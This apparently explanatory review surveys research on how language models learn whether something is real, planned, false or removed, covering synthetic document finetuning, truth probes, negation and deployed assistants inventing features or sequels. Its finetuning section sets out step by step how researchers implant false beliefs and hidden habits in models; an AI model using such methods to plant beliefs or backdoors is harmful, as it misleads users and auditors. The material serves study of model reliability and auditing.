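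A model can avoid most of the difficulty by describing plans in the past tense. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) grades answers written from the standpoint of an earlier date, and its rules allow a model to state that an event was scheduled or announced but not that it had already happened. Saying that an event was scheduled also stays accurate after the planned date. For example, "In 2024, the company planned to launch the product in 2025" is true whether the product came out on time, late or not at all. A useful answer would add that the planned date has passed.

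## Training experiments: what models learn from documents labelled false

When a model presents a retracted paper as sound, an outsider usually can't tell whether its training data included the retraction notice. Researchers can remove that doubt by writing the training documents themselves and putting a notice on every one. If the model still comes to treat the content as true, a missing notice can't be the reason.

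The main experiments of this kind use *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim, so that the model comes to believe it. "Believe" here means to answer and act as if the claim were true. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) calls this method the standard tool for giving models chosen beliefs. Safety researchers use it, for example, to build models with known hidden faults and test whether auditors can find them.

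### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They followed the same steps for each claim:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting evidence and deals with knock-on effects. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, would a year on Earth still be the same length?
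2. Have a language model list types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), think of ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.
3. Put a short, meaningless tag at the top of each document, and leave the tag out of the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. Then mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
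4. Train the model to predict the next token of this mixture, as in pretraining.

The tag and the web pages stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on a claim about a drug might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy.

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how believable they were to begin with.

| Class | Claims | Example |
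|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion protections |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never put it into effect |

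Several of these claims concern reality status. Kansas voters rejected the amendment, so a model that believes the Kansas claim treats a rejected proposal as law. The tariff claim makes the opposite error, describing a plan that at least partly took effect as one that never did. Another claim says a committee of the US drug regulator voted 12–0 to recommend a drug whose path to approval was in fact controversial. Slocum and colleagues also include the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, the month it became a member.

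### How they scored belief

In the basic test, the model answers open-ended questions about the topic. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads each answer alongside descriptions of the true and the false version of events and decides which version the answer fits. Slocum and colleagues discard answers that fit neither clearly, so the score is:

belief rate = answers fitting the false version / (answers fitting the false version + answers fitting the true version)

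In harder tests, the model either reads both descriptions in full and judges which is more likely, or does a task where the claim matters only indirectly. For example, one model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and then had to write code for a smart oven.

Training produced firm belief in most of the plausible claims. Belief typically appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. It fell only slightly when the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Belief in egregious claims was less robust. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

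That inconsistency is a reason to be careful with the word "belief". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes an implanted claim, because the model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts.

The scoring also counts only answers that commit to one version of events, so the belief rate doesn't measure how often a model commits, which matters for reality status. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions about the Kansas amendment. If 30 answers treat it as passed, 10 treat it as rejected, and 60 say that it was on the ballot but the user should check the result, the belief rate is 75%, even though most answers were appropriately cautious. For events after the cutoff, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about 20% of the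 time, and the scores leave out those refusals.

### Warnings on every document

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with warnings in the documents. The shortest warning was one sentence at the top of every document, disclosing that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. They also tried a more eye-catching notice, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

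| Training material | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a one-sentence warning | Belief fell | Little or no effect |
| Documents with a warning naming the false parts | Belief fell | Little or no effect |
| Documents "from Makebelievistan" | Belief fell | Little or no effect |
| Conversations with a warning in the user's or the assistant's turn | Belief fell | No effect |
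| Documents with an instruction to pretend | No belief | Belief survived, but fell substantially when the model compared the two descriptions |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend | No belief | No belief |

When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false. Training on the same documents still implanted the claims. Thelwall's results on retracted papers showed a similar contrast, but there the retraction notice may have been missing from the training data.

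Instructing the model to pretend worked much better. In the successful version, each training example was a conversation that began with the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. When Slocum and colleagues tested the model without this opening, it answered as though it had never learned the claim.

Other signals of unreliability had little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none, and it made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it is hard to tell why, because this change altered much more of the text and the biggest drop was on the test that uses highly technical descriptions. The results for names and affiliations give little support to earlier research suggesting that models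 learn to trust reliable-looking sources more.

The original model also rated many of the unlabelled documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning, and then found that implanting the false claims still worked as usual.

An informal experiment shared online suggested that the wording of a warning may matter more than how conspicuous it is. Flat denial again did little to reduce belief. Warnings of about the same length lowered it significantly when they attributed the text to a known fiction writer or had a credible expert dispute it. But the experiment used only one claim, and its author later agreed that the difference came largely from phrasing specific to that claim. The result is mainly a reason to test more kinds of label.

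### Why the warning gets lost

Part of the explanation probably lies in what next-token prediction rewards. For a document with a warning at the top, the training loss has two parts:

loss = −Σ log p(warning token | earlier tokens) − Σ log p(body token | warning, earlier body tokens)

A one-sentence warning is around 20 tokens and the body is about 500, so the warning makes up only about 4% of the text. The warning is also the same in every document, so once the model has memorised it, the warning adds almost nothing to the training loss. Nearly all of the remaining training signal comes from predicting the body.

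The model could reduce the second part of the loss by learning either that Kansas voters approved the amendment or that documents with this warning say they did. The two lessons are equally useful for predicting the training documents. They lead to different predictions only for texts about the amendment that have no warning, and a random sample of web pages would contain few of those, if any. Nothing in the training therefore pushes the model towards the second lesson.

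This would also explain why warnings helped with absurd claims. A model that adopted the inverse cube law everywhere would get worse at predicting ordinary physics, so associating the claim with the warning may be the easier change. Adopting a different result for the Kansas vote would affect very few other predictions. Slocum and colleagues found that a claim's initial plausibility predicted how well it took hold. The probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for around 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

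An experiment by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, supports this explanation. They tried to train a model to believe any claim placed in a special field of its prompt, but only while the claim was there. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in the field before each document. When they trained on documents alone, the model often asserted false claims even when the field was missing. They then added ordinary conversations in which the field was missing, empty or irrelevant, with answers from the original model. With these conversations and a low learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step), the model believed the claims no more than the original model did when the field was missing, but it believed them more at higher learning rates. So a model can learn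 to make a claim depend on something earlier in the text if its training includes examples of how to respond without it. However, Sutradhar and Roger's field contained the claim itself, not a warning against it.

The warning that summarised the story and identified its false parts was much longer than the one-sentence warning, but it worked no better on plausible claims. The warning's small share of the text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

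Slocum and colleagues explain differently why pretending works. They suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how it plays that role but not its normal answers. The model could also have copied the false story from the prompt instead of learning it. But the documents with an instruction to pretend also included a summary of the story, and the model still came to treat the plausible claims as true. The conversational format must therefore have contributed, perhaps because models are used to following instructions in conversations and not in the middle of a document.

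*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides independent evidence for the role explanation. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 questions and answers for each. The models took on the character's identity 98% of the time. But when the researchers wrote a false belief from the period into a model's reply and then challenged it, the model defended the belief only 14% of the time, and measurements of its internal state barely changed. With more intensive character training, in which the model also learned from its own reflections in character, it defended the belief 62% of the time. These results suggest that a role can keep what a model says separate from what it otherwise treats as true, but less well as the training becomes more intensive.

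Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues on philosophical grounds that a model can absorb the patterns of human testimony, such as how a laboratory report or a citation normally reads, without keeping the record behind a claim or any means of checking it. Corrections that people made before training can still benefit the model, but only if their effects survive the selection of texts and the training. Reynolds points out that dense propaganda can leave traces as lasting as those of careful measurement. If that is right, a retracted finding that many texts still repeat will usually influence a model more than its retraction notice does. Reynolds reports no experiment, but the predictions fit both Thelwall's results and those of Slocum and colleagues.

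### Models do know that Hogwarts is fictional

Models are very good at recognising famous fiction, even though novels rarely remind readers that the story is invented. Training therefore does not simply discard information about what is real.

Nutter and colleagues measured this by giving a model a text such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of the two possible next words:

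chance of being real = p("real") / (p("real") + p("fictional"))

Averaging over several wordings, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. On average, it rated real things about 85 percentage points more likely to be real than famous fictional ones.

Fiction probably differs from the labelled documents in the amount and variety of evidence that it is untrue. Training data includes the Harry Potter novels, but also reviews, interviews with the author, articles about the films and encyclopedia entries that call Harry a character. These texts directly address the story's fictional status, in many different words. Much of the story also conflicts with what the model has learned elsewhere about the world, which makes it more like an egregious claim than a plausible one. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues,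 one repeated warning was the only sign that tens of thousands of documents were false, and all the text below it presented the claim as true.

So pretraining can teach a model something's status when many independent texts discuss it. This suggests that models can learn the status of a famous cancelled product or a landmark overruling. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for an obscure roadmap entry, which may have no coverage apart from the company's own page. The test is also easy, because it asks directly whether something is real.

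Finetuning can also weaken a model's grasp of what is fictional. Nutter and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an AI system with hidden habits, such as promoting itself. The documents mentioned invented companies but were unrelated to Harry Potter. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, and the Tyrell Corporation 53%. Adding a masked tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used halved the average for fictional things, from 52% to 26%, though Nutter and colleagues write that it largely removed the problem. The damage also depends on the training method. Sutradhar and Roger ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-8B. Their method, which puts the claim in a field of the prompt, kept most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while implanting single claims did not.

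### From "false" to "planned"

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on documents labelled as proposals, roadmaps or deprecated features. The warnings in these studies were all about falsehood, so applying the results to whether something is proposed, planned, deprecated or shipped needs some justification.

The strongest reason to expect the same failure with plans is that they are plausible. If a company plans to add offline mode, nothing else a model has learned rules out that the feature exists. Most plans therefore resemble the claims for which warnings did little or nothing. That group includes the Kansas amendment, a real proposal that voters rejected. Slocum and colleagues report results by class rather than by claim, but their findings suggest that a notice at the top of every document wouldn't reliably stop a model from learning that such a proposal had passed.

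The closest real counterpart to the documents in these experiments is a text like PEP 690, which has the single word "Rejected" above its long specification. That label is, if anything, weaker than the experimental ones, because it is easily lost when the text is copied.

Most writing about plans, such as roadmaps, has words like "will", "we aim to" or "once implemented" in the sentences that describe the feature, so a model has to predict those words along with the content. Synthetic documents have few such markers. Sutradhar and Roger's procedure, for instance, includes a final edit that removes hedging. The experiments therefore test whether a banner can override confident text. They do not show what models learn from text that is tentative throughout.

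The meaning of the label could matter too. Long, persuasive documents labelled false are rare outside these experiments, whereas drafts, deprecation notices and roadmaps are common. A model may have learned from pretraining how such common documents relate to the products that later ship, and could use that when it learns from a new one. But "planned" gives the model much less reason than "false" to doubt any particular sentence, because a description of a planned feature can be accurate in every detail except that the feature doesn't exist yet.

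Few real features are described in 40,000 documents, or even in the 2,000 at which belief was still weak, so a model may remember too little about a minor proposal to make a premature claim about it. But if it does learn the content, it has probably seen the label even less often than the content.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a finished assistant, whereas models learn most of what they know in pretraining. Nutter and colleagues found that the stage of training affects how well a model separates real things from invented ones. They trained the pre-assistant version of Qwen3-14B on the synthetic documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. The combined model believed in the invented companies just as strongly, but it gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real instead of 55%. Some of the confusion in these experiments may therefore come from retraining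 a finished assistant, and labels in ordinary pretraining data could have more effect than the experiments suggest.

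## Measurements inside models: is status represented at all?

A model that recommends a removed function may have retained no information about the removal, or may have retained it without using it. The recommendation looks the same either way, but researchers who have the model's weights can look for that information in its internal activity.

### What a linear probe does

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on those numbers without changing the language model. Researchers run labelled sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and find the weighted sum that best separates the labels. They then test the probe on new sentences.

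Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula for true and false statements:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations at the last token, after subtracting the average, and w is the probe's list of weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives w·h.

The probes were almost perfect on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", from the early layers onward. The activations therefore contain something correlated with truth, but it may not be truth itself. Poulis and colleagues tried the probes from layers 4 to 10 on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", and the probes got nearly all of them backwards. These probes had picked up a pattern that matches truth only when the sentence has no "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

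Researchers also need to check that a probe isn't so flexible that it can fit any set of labels. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports probes that separate short from long time horizons with about 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when the labels were shuffled or when a random direction replaced the trained one.

### Why "false" is not "planned"

A true/false probe can't settle whether a model represents "planned" as a status of its own, because several statuses make the same sentence false.

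| Status of offline mode | "The app has offline mode" | "The app used to have offline mode" | "The company plans to add offline mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | True | False | False |
| Planned | False | False | True |
| Rejected | False | False | False |
| Removed | False | True | False |

A perfect probe would give the same result for planned, rejected and removed features in the first column. Running it on all three sentences would distinguish the four statuses, but would show only that the model can evaluate sentences about plans, not that it represents offline mode as planned when someone asks how to use it.

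A statement can be true even if the thing it describes doesn't exist. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about fictional worlds such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on fictional truths worked well on real-world facts, and vice versa. A probe like this could therefore score an accurate description of a rejected proposal as true.

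Tense is an obvious candidate for a more specific signal. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could tell past, present and future tense apart perfectly in two models. The probes scored above 90% even at the input layer, before the model had combined information across words. A probe trained to separate "will add" from "added" could therefore succeed using grammar alone. A probe that did so would fail on the specification in PEP 690, which describes a rejected feature largely in the present tense.

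Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent possibility. They compared sentences about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable). They averaged the differences in activations between paired sentences to get a direction for each contrast. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the model's own sentence probabilities, and often much better. But a feature on a roadmap is normally as probable as one that has shipped, so a model could make all these distinctions and still confuse the two.

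No published study seems to have trained a probe to separate planned things from existing ones while keeping tense and plausibility the same.

### A signal for outdated facts

Evidence about outdated claims is more closely related to this question. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something. They trained a probe to predict whether the answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026.

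Elbadry and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it hadn't been trained on. Its scores were higher at first, partly because the year in the question revealed the answer, so they restricted the test to years after the cutoff.

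The result is surprising, since a model can't have read about a change that happened after its training data ends. The probe presumably picks up on whatever makes a change likely, such as the kind of job or how long the person had held it. Still, when Elbadry and colleagues simulated checking only a fifth of the answers, the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, while a simple estimate based on how changeable such facts are caught 49%. The probe's direction was also almost unrelated to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, so a model can show this signal while giving a confident answer.

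A second probe distinguished between wrong answers about changed facts that named former holders of the position and those that matched nobody on record. It averaged 0.96. The software equivalent would be telling a removed function from one that never existed, though nobody has tested that here. The result doesn't show whether models represent planned status, because every fact in the data has a current answer and none is merely scheduled.

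### Real or fictional

Sutradhar and Roger measured how training on false claims affects how well a model tells real things from invented ones. They used the "real or fictional?" test that Nutter and colleagues applied to Harry Potter, which gives p, the probability the model assigns to something being real. The test measures output probabilities, not activations, but it shows a preference that a written answer would not. They averaged p over three wordings of the question and three sets of opening instructions. *Separation* is the average p for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no distinction.

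Sutradhar and Roger used two sets of 24 matched pairs. One paired famous fictional things with real things of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The other paired names they had made up with real ones, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. Matching the types keeps the model from scoring well merely by treating schools as more real than minerals.

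| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented names | Average p for invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained to believe any claim in a field of its prompt | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The drop from 0.938 to 0.620 came entirely from the models accepting invented things. They remained just as sure that olivine and the Irrawaddy were real. Documents written to present one false claim as fact had made the models more likely to believe in an invented mineral that the documents never mentioned.

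Famous fiction held up much better, as one would expect if models learn its status from the many texts that discuss it. An obscure roadmap feature is closer to orrenite, because few texts discuss it. The damage to famous fiction was also far smaller than Nutter and colleagues had found with a larger model and different documents, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

The test offers only two words, and neither fits a planned feature, which is not fictional but doesn't exist yet. A high p for such a feature could mean that the model represents the feature as shipped, or only that it represents the plan as genuine.

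### Words about falsity

Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether a model that repeats a false claim still represents it internally as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words those activations would make the model more likely to produce. At each token, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were on a list of words about falsity, which included "wrong", "mistaken", "bogus" and Chinese words with similar meanings.

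In one reading, taken just after the model had read a claim in its prompt, the original model averaged 0.534 falsity words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. Models trained on documents about one false claim averaged 0.006 for that claim and 0.324 for other false claims, so training had removed the reaction to the claim they had learned. The model trained to believe anything in the special field scored about 0.01 for both true and false claims.

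Sutradhar and Roger needed this reading because they had trained one version of the model to raise their main measure, the *belief rate*. This is the share of responses that act on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. They warn that rewarding such responses directly makes the belief rate harder to trust, since the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. The falsity count is better evidence because they never trained the model on it.

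The count is also a flawed measure. Training lowered it even for false statements outside the special field, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so a low count may partly reflect a general loss of scepticism. The model was more likely to abandon claims with higher counts when a user objected, but only in the version trained with rewards.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate false statements from true ones, then tested them on false claims implanted in a model. The probes distinguished most of these claims from genuine knowledge. The exceptions were three of the five claims about events before the knowledge cutoff and all five about later events, including the claim that the US never put its April 2025 tariff plan into effect. These exceptions are the claims most like ordinary mistakes about status.

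### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) also compared famous fiction with newly made-up content, to see how much each disturbs a model's judgment of true statements. They tested 21 models on true statements, false ones, fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and synthetic ones about newly made-up places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

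One experiment put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in the prompt as a "belief context", then had the model judge whether a true statement was true, false or neither. For statements about cities, the median model rejected 27% of the true statements it had previously accepted after seeing the fictional statements, and just over half after the synthetic ones. For word definitions, it rejected 34% after fictional statements and 49% or 67% after synthetic ones, depending on how the made-up words were built.

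In the other experiment they retrained a probe with the fictional or synthetic statements relabelled as true. The new probe rejected under 8% of the true statements that the old one had accepted, and under 2% for cities. Relabelling changes the probe but not the model's activations, so this result doesn't show that the models' inner beliefs are stable while their answers are not. The small effect shows that true statements remain easy to pick out when the labels change, but the experiment didn't test whether they would remain so after the model had read 100 strange sentences.

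The prompting result is more relevant to reality status, since documents about an unreleased product are full of names a model has never seen. Dies and colleagues mention evolving facts as an extension they haven't tested.

### "Not" is present but outweighed

Many status markers contain a negation, such as "not yet available" or "no longer supported". Two 2026 studies examined how models process "not" internally.

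Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The second question is odd enough that a model might reasonably take "not" for a slip. But models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, and the internal measurements suggest a reason.

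Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" changes the computation in four open models. It weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour cities in general and certain popular cities in particular. When a model failed, these changes still occurred but were smaller. One component of Gemma 3 12B normally gave over a third of its attention to words like "Spain". Negation cut this to 9% when the model succeeded and 17% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to make a larger shift when its original answer was more confident. On question sets not used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%, which supports their diagnosis.

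*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that six open models gave to a right and a wrong ending for unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The right ending was more probable only 45% to 58% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Yet adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right ending in at least 95% of cases, so the models had registered the word, but in roughly half the cases the shift was too small to put the right ending first.

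They traced much of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". When they stopped the last position from drawing on most of the earlier words in those layers, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model after seeing the results, so the reported gain is somewhat inflated.

The two studies disagree about the main mechanism. Yoon and colleagues describe suppression of the original answer and a bias towards favourite answers. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly build a representation of the negated idea, such as "solid" or "liquid" for "not gas". The prompts may explain the difference, since "Madrid" has no natural opposite. Both studies found a negation signal that stronger associations can override.

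Neither tested "not shipped" or "no longer supported", but the same competition seems likely there. Suppose a prompt says "`draw_line` is no longer supported" and asks for code that draws a line. The notice has to outweigh all the tutorials in the model's training data that use `draw_line`. If so, models should have more trouble with removed functions, which are often very familiar, than with planned features, which few texts describe. Naming the replacement should also help, because it gives the model a specific alternative to promote. That would fit the earlier finding by Ashik and colleagues that models rarely ignored a removal notice when the prompt named a replacement.

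### When the model learned something

A model could resolve some conflicts between old and new information if it kept track of which came later. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, showed that a model can retain a trace of training order. They finetuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another, with a made-up name for each person. A probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe hadn't been trained on. In a version with two training stages, the model was finetuned further to report which stage a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time.

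The signal reflects when the model last trained on something, not when the thing happened. Repeating an early set of training data at the end of training moved it to the "most recent" position. If a model trained on a 2024 removal notice first and a 2015 tutorial later, the tutorial would appear more recent.

In another experiment, each person appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each. Probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data erased the signal. Old and new statements about the same function resemble this harder case. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use the signal in normal operation.

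### Signals that a model may not use

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can recover information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Shared Imagination* found a similar gap in behaviour. Models could often identify an invented concept when asked, but they answered questions about it anyway.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by *steering*, which means adding the direction to the model's activations while it answers. The evidence of use is strongest for tense. Klerings and colleagues changed the tense of freely written sentences as intended at least 94% of the time. The evidence is less clear for truth. Ying and colleagues found one direction that separated true from false across all their kinds of statement, but steering along it made a model's factual answers slightly worse. Directions specific to one kind of truth helped a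 little. The general direction would be the most convenient for a monitor because it works across kinds of statement, but it may play little part in producing answers.

A probe's failure is weak evidence too, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. A probe's success may also depend on familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested whether true and false statements stay separable when they are rephrased to be less like training text, and concluded that the separation relies on superficial resemblance to that text.

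Suppose a user asks how to turn on lazy imports, and a probe detects the rejection of PEP 690 in the model's activations. If the model still recommends the proposed `-L` flag, training it on more notices of the rejection might not help, because the information is already there. Researchers could strengthen the signal and see whether the model stops recommending `-L`. But Elbadry and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that changing an answer by steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the steered direction.

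## Deployed assistants: features, policies and releases that do not exist

Outsiders can't run probes on the models behind ChatGPT or Google Search. They see only the answers, and they mostly hear about the ones that caused problems.

### The feature ChatGPT made up

Soundslice is a website for practising music. One of its tools scans photographs of sheet music and turns them into notation that users can edit and play back. Adrian Holovaty, one of its developers, watches the error logs to see which images scan badly. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) reports that people began uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the months before July 2025. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, guitar music written in ordinary typed characters, which the scanner wasn't built to read.

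Holovaty couldn't explain the uploads for weeks. Then he tried ChatGPT, and it directed him to Soundslice, as it had other people, to create an account and import tablature to hear it played. Soundslice had never had such an importer and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, had never advertised one.

New users kept arriving with the wrong idea of what the site could do. Holovaty considered putting disclaimers all over the product, but the company built the importer instead and added a mention of it to the text in its scanning tool. He was happy to add something useful, but wondered whether a company should be developing features "in response to misinformation".

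Building the importer made ChatGPT's claim true, which makes earlier answers harder to grade. Suppose a researcher saved one of these answers in May 2025 and checks it against the site today. The researcher would mark it correct, although it was false when the user received it. To grade it properly, the researcher needs the date of the answer and the date the importer launched. Holovaty's post shows only that the importer existed by 7 July 2025.

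If a model makes the same claim now, it is correct, but possibly by luck. The model could have learned about the importer from Soundslice, or it could be making the claim for the same reason ChatGPT did before the importer existed. Asking the model when Soundslice added the feature would help show which explanation is right.

It used to be correct to say that the company doesn't support ASCII tab, but that answer is now outdated. Holovaty's own post could lead a model to give it. He writes "We've never supported ASCII tab" two paragraphs before he says that the company has built an importer. A retrieval system that fetched only the first passage would give the model a first-hand source for the wrong answer.

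### Invention or a misread request?

It isn't clear that ChatGPT confused a proposal with a product here, because Holovaty mentions no feature request or roadmap. He writes that an importer was near the bottom of his "Software I expected to write in 2025" list, but this reads as a joke about how unlikely it was. ChatGPT may have guessed that the importer existed, since Soundslice plays music from notation and tablature is a kind of notation. Models invent plausible function names in code in much the same way.

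A researcher would first need to check whether anyone had publicly asked Soundslice for the feature before the uploads began. If nobody had, and the company had never discussed it in public, ChatGPT had no proposal to misread. If somebody had, the researcher would still need to know whether the request reached the model, either through its training data or through a web search during the conversation. Only OpenAI could check that.

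Researchers could test whether models mistake requested features for existing ones. They would collect features that users of small products had publicly requested but never got, pair each with an equally plausible feature that nobody had requested, and ask a model how to use them. If the model gave instructions for both kinds equally often, guessing would be enough to explain cases like Soundslice. A higher rate for the requested features would suggest that models do make this mistake. Plausibility would be hard to match, because people tend to request the features that a product seems to be missing.

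### Sequels, pranks and horror stories

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are easier to investigate because they link to web pages, so a reader can often compare the answer with its source.

In December 2024, Google's AI Overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* that did not exist. The journalist Jason Schreier was looking forward to telling his children about it until he scrolled down and found that there was no sequel. Willison (2024), in *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, repeated the search. The Overview gave a plot and directors for *Encanto 2: A New Generation* and said it was "scheduled for release in the United States on August 25, 2024". The first link led to Idea Wiki, where fans write up films they have imagined, and which describes its contents as including "potential sequels and new series that have yet to exist". The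 release date came from the infobox on the fan's page.

The Overview presented one fan's idea as a studio's plan. Four months after the supposed release date, it also still described the film as upcoming. Further down, the answer included some contrary evidence, a report that one of the original directors had "hinted" that a sequel might be in the works. That would be an odd thing to report about a film that already had a release date.

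Some of Willison's readers objected to the word "hallucinates", because the model had done its job of summarising the pages it was given. Willison agreed that this wasn't a classic hallucination from a model's memory, but still blamed Google's system as a whole, which should allow for unreliable sources. People often search for sequels that don't exist, so Google could treat those searches with extra care. The right fix depends on whether the passage given to the model included the wiki's notice, which a screenshot of the answer can't show. If it did, the model ignored a status marker. If Google's software had left the notice out, a better model might have made the same mistake.

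Sometimes an assistant probably repeats a false claim because the copy it used lacked the correction. Ben Black, who runs a Welsh community news site, published an April Fools' story in 2020 claiming that the town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had picked it up, and that version stayed online. BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* reports that Black searched for his old stories five years later and found a Google AI Overview that repeated the claim, though with the word "reportedly". A driving website had also published the story as fact. Black blamed the use of his article, but the claim could have come from any of these copies, and only his was marked as a prank.

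Missing markers are a less convincing excuse for the errors reported in *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, Harrison Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism. The SCP Foundation is a huge collaborative fiction project whose contributors write horror stories in the form of research files. Its website carries a prominent disclaimer. In 2026, Futurism found at least 20 Overviews that presented the project's creatures and objects as real. One described "an anomalous, ambulatory human head" that walks on the sea floor, and added that DNA and dental records had identified its owner. Another began "Hello, I am SCP-426", which is the name of a fictional toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person.

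Models usually recognise famous fiction when asked directly, but these searches contained only a catalogue number. Most people who type one in are probably fans who want the story and don't expect to be told that it is fiction. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that most are fans, but points out that some may be children trying to find out whether a frightening story is true. For them, an answer that never mentions fiction is wrong. Some of the Overviews used words such as "lore", which would help only a reader who already suspected that the files were stories.

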